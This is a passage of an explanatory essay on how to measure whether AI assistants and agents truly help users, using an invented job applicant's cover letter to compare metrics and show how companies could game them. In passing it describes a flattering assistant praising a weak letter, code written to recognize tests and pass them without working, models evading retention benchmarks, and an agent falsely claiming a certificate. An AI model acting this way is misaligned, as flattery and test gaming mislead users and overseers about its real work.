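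A rule requiring a feature, such as the break reminders OpenAI already shows, is fairly easy to enforce because an inspector can check whether the product has it. A ban on excessive engagement would be much harder to enforce, because a simple limit on minutes would treat Ben's daily hour the same as an hour of Portuguese practice. A reminder avoids this problem by leaving the choice to the user, but for the same reason it does little to protect someone who already wants to stop and can't.

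A regulator could learn more by asking for a company's records. Leaked documents revealed how Facebook weighted comments and angry reactions, and journalists' interviews revealed how the flattering model HH affected daily returns. Records of launch decisions would show which numbers a company relied on and what its staff warned about. A regulator could then see whether the company had overruled its own testers because daily use went up, even without a perfect measure of benefit.

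### Eva's cover letter

Better measures of an assistant's value exist, but they can give conflicting results. For example, Eva, an invented bookkeeper, wants a payroll job, but the advertisement lists a certificate she doesn't have. She asks an assistant to help with her cover letter, which would take her 90 minutes to write alone.

One assistant polishes a job applicant's cover letter in ten minutes and calls it excellent. She sends it, hears nothing, and comes back eight times over the next month to apply for other jobs with similar letters. A different assistant points out the missing certificate and asks what payroll work she has done. This takes 40 minutes and annoys her, but the letter now explains why she could do the job. She gets an interview and comes back twice to prepare for it.

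| Measure | Flattering assistant | Critical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Return visits in the next month | 8 | 2 |
| Task completed (letter sent) | yes | yes |
| Rating at the end of the session | 5 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| Rating a month later | 2 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| Time saved on the letter | 80 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Interview | no | yes |
| Pressure to stay when she says goodbye | none | none |

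The better assistant happens to score higher on session length here, because good advice took longer. The worse one scores higher on time saved and also on return visits, because Eva still needs a job.

Task completion is the most obvious replacement for engagement. It measures whether users got what they asked for, and a company can estimate it by using a language model to review its logs. Outside researchers can do the same with conversations that users donate. But Eva asked for a letter and both assistants produced one, so this measure would not distinguish them. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish a person's immediate desires from their final goals, and give the example of a user who asks for code that passes its tests. An assistant could write code that recognizes the tests and passes them without working properly, and the log would still show a completed task. A company could also raise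 its completion rate by steering people toward easy requests or by counting every "thanks" as a success.

Asking Eva again a month later is more informative, because by then she knows what happened. Either the company or independent researchers who recruit their own participants can send such a survey. The delay reduces the effect of flattery but doesn't remove it. If the first assistant had convinced Eva that employers were ignoring her out of prejudice, she might blame them and still give it five stars. Also, only some people will answer, and those who had a bad experience may have deleted the app. A company that wanted a better score could survey only its current users, or ask after a week, when Eva was still hopeful.

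Time saved matters most to people who use an assistant for work. It requires an estimate of how long the task would have taken otherwise:

$$\text{time saved} = t_{\text{alone}} - (t_{\text{asking}} + t_{\text{checking}} + t_{\text{repairing}}).$$

In Eva's case the last two terms are zero, because she sends both letters without checking them. An employer could measure $t_{\text{alone}}$ properly by giving a random half of its staff the same task without an assistant. A company that has only its logs must guess, and can easily guess too high. If Eva uses the assistant to send 20 letters in a day, the company might claim to have saved her 30 hours, although she would never have written 20 letters by hand. The measure also doesn't account for quality, as Eva's 80 minutes illustrate.

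Whether she gets an interview is much closer to what she cares about. The assistant's developer can't see it in a log, but it could ask her, and a university careers office or an unemployment agency might already know. One interview proves little, since Eva may simply have been lucky. For a yes-or-no outcome, the $16/d^2$ rule for the size of each group becomes

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

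where $p$ is the average rate and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. Detecting an increase from 10 to 15 percent in the share of applicants who get interviews would take about 700 applicants per group. That's a small number for a company with hundreds of millions of users, so cost is a poor excuse for never trying.

It is harder to get honest results from everyone. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants get interviews. If all ten report back but only 30 of the others do, the interview rate appears to be 25 percent instead of 10. A company could also raise the true rate without helping anyone, by encouraging applicants to exaggerate or to apply for jobs they are overqualified for. Even if a better letter honestly helps Eva, another applicant may lose out, because there is still only one payroll job.

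To measure slower effects, a company can keep a random group of users on an older version, or without a particular feature, for a year or more. Facebook learned about the long-run harm from lower-quality posts this way. Such a comparison can't score Eva's session, but it could show whether people like her find work sooner with one version than with another. Only the company can run it on the real product. The comparison group misses a year of improvements, and assistants are changing so quickly that many of its members might switch to a rival. If the company compares only how often each group returns, it is still measuring engagement. It could also stop the comparison while the numbers still look good.

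Benchmarks for manipulative retention are the easiest for outsiders to run, since they require only access to the product. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues of how companion apps respond to a goodbye could serve as one. Such a benchmark detects a specific harm that is rewarded when companies measure session length. But it doesn't measure help, so a program that answered every message with "Goodbye" would get a perfect score, and neither of Eva's assistants would fail. A company might also train its model to avoid the kinds of pressure being tested while the model learned others, such as always ending an answer with an unfinished thought.

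A combination of these measures would be harder to game than any one of them. An assistant that hurried people through their tasks would score better on time saved but worse on delayed ratings. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each measure, as Facebook did with comments and likes. If a company chooses the weights after seeing the results, it can make almost any version look like an improvement.

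### When the user isn't there

Session length works even less well for agents, which are assistants that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Friar expects OpenAI's next products to include agents that run continuously and act across different tools. Users may spend less time with these agents because the agents do more.

Suppose Eva spends four minutes asking an agent to find payroll jobs and draft applications. It works for six hours while she sleeps, and she then spends 11 minutes reviewing 12 drafts. Doing the same work in conversation with a chatbot would have taken her five hours. Her time with the product has fallen by 95 percent, to 15 minutes, and she has probably sent fewer messages too. By the measure of depth in OpenAI's adoption report, she would appear to be losing interest.

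If the company instead counted the agent's six hours as use, a slower agent that needed nine hours for the same drafts would score 50 percent higher. With usage fees, the slower agent might also bring in more money if the extra hours meant extra steps.

Return visits become ambiguous in a new way, because an agent can cause them by asking for permission. Eva may open the app 12 times if the agent checks with her before each of the 12 applications, but only once if it shows her a single list. The 2025 version of the Model Spec told models to agree with the user in advance on what they may do, partly to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and warned that constant requests could teach people to approve everything automatically. It also listed the text a model generates as a side effect, since reading it can take up the user's time. Couchsurfing had treated time on its website in much the same way.

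Fewer interruptions aren't always better. An agent that never asked might send an application to Eva's current employer, or claim she had the certificate. Her 15 minutes would look like a success until she had to explain the agent's mistake. To judge the agent, the company would need to know how many of the 12 applications Eva would have sent herself, how long she spent correcting the others, and whether any led to an interview.
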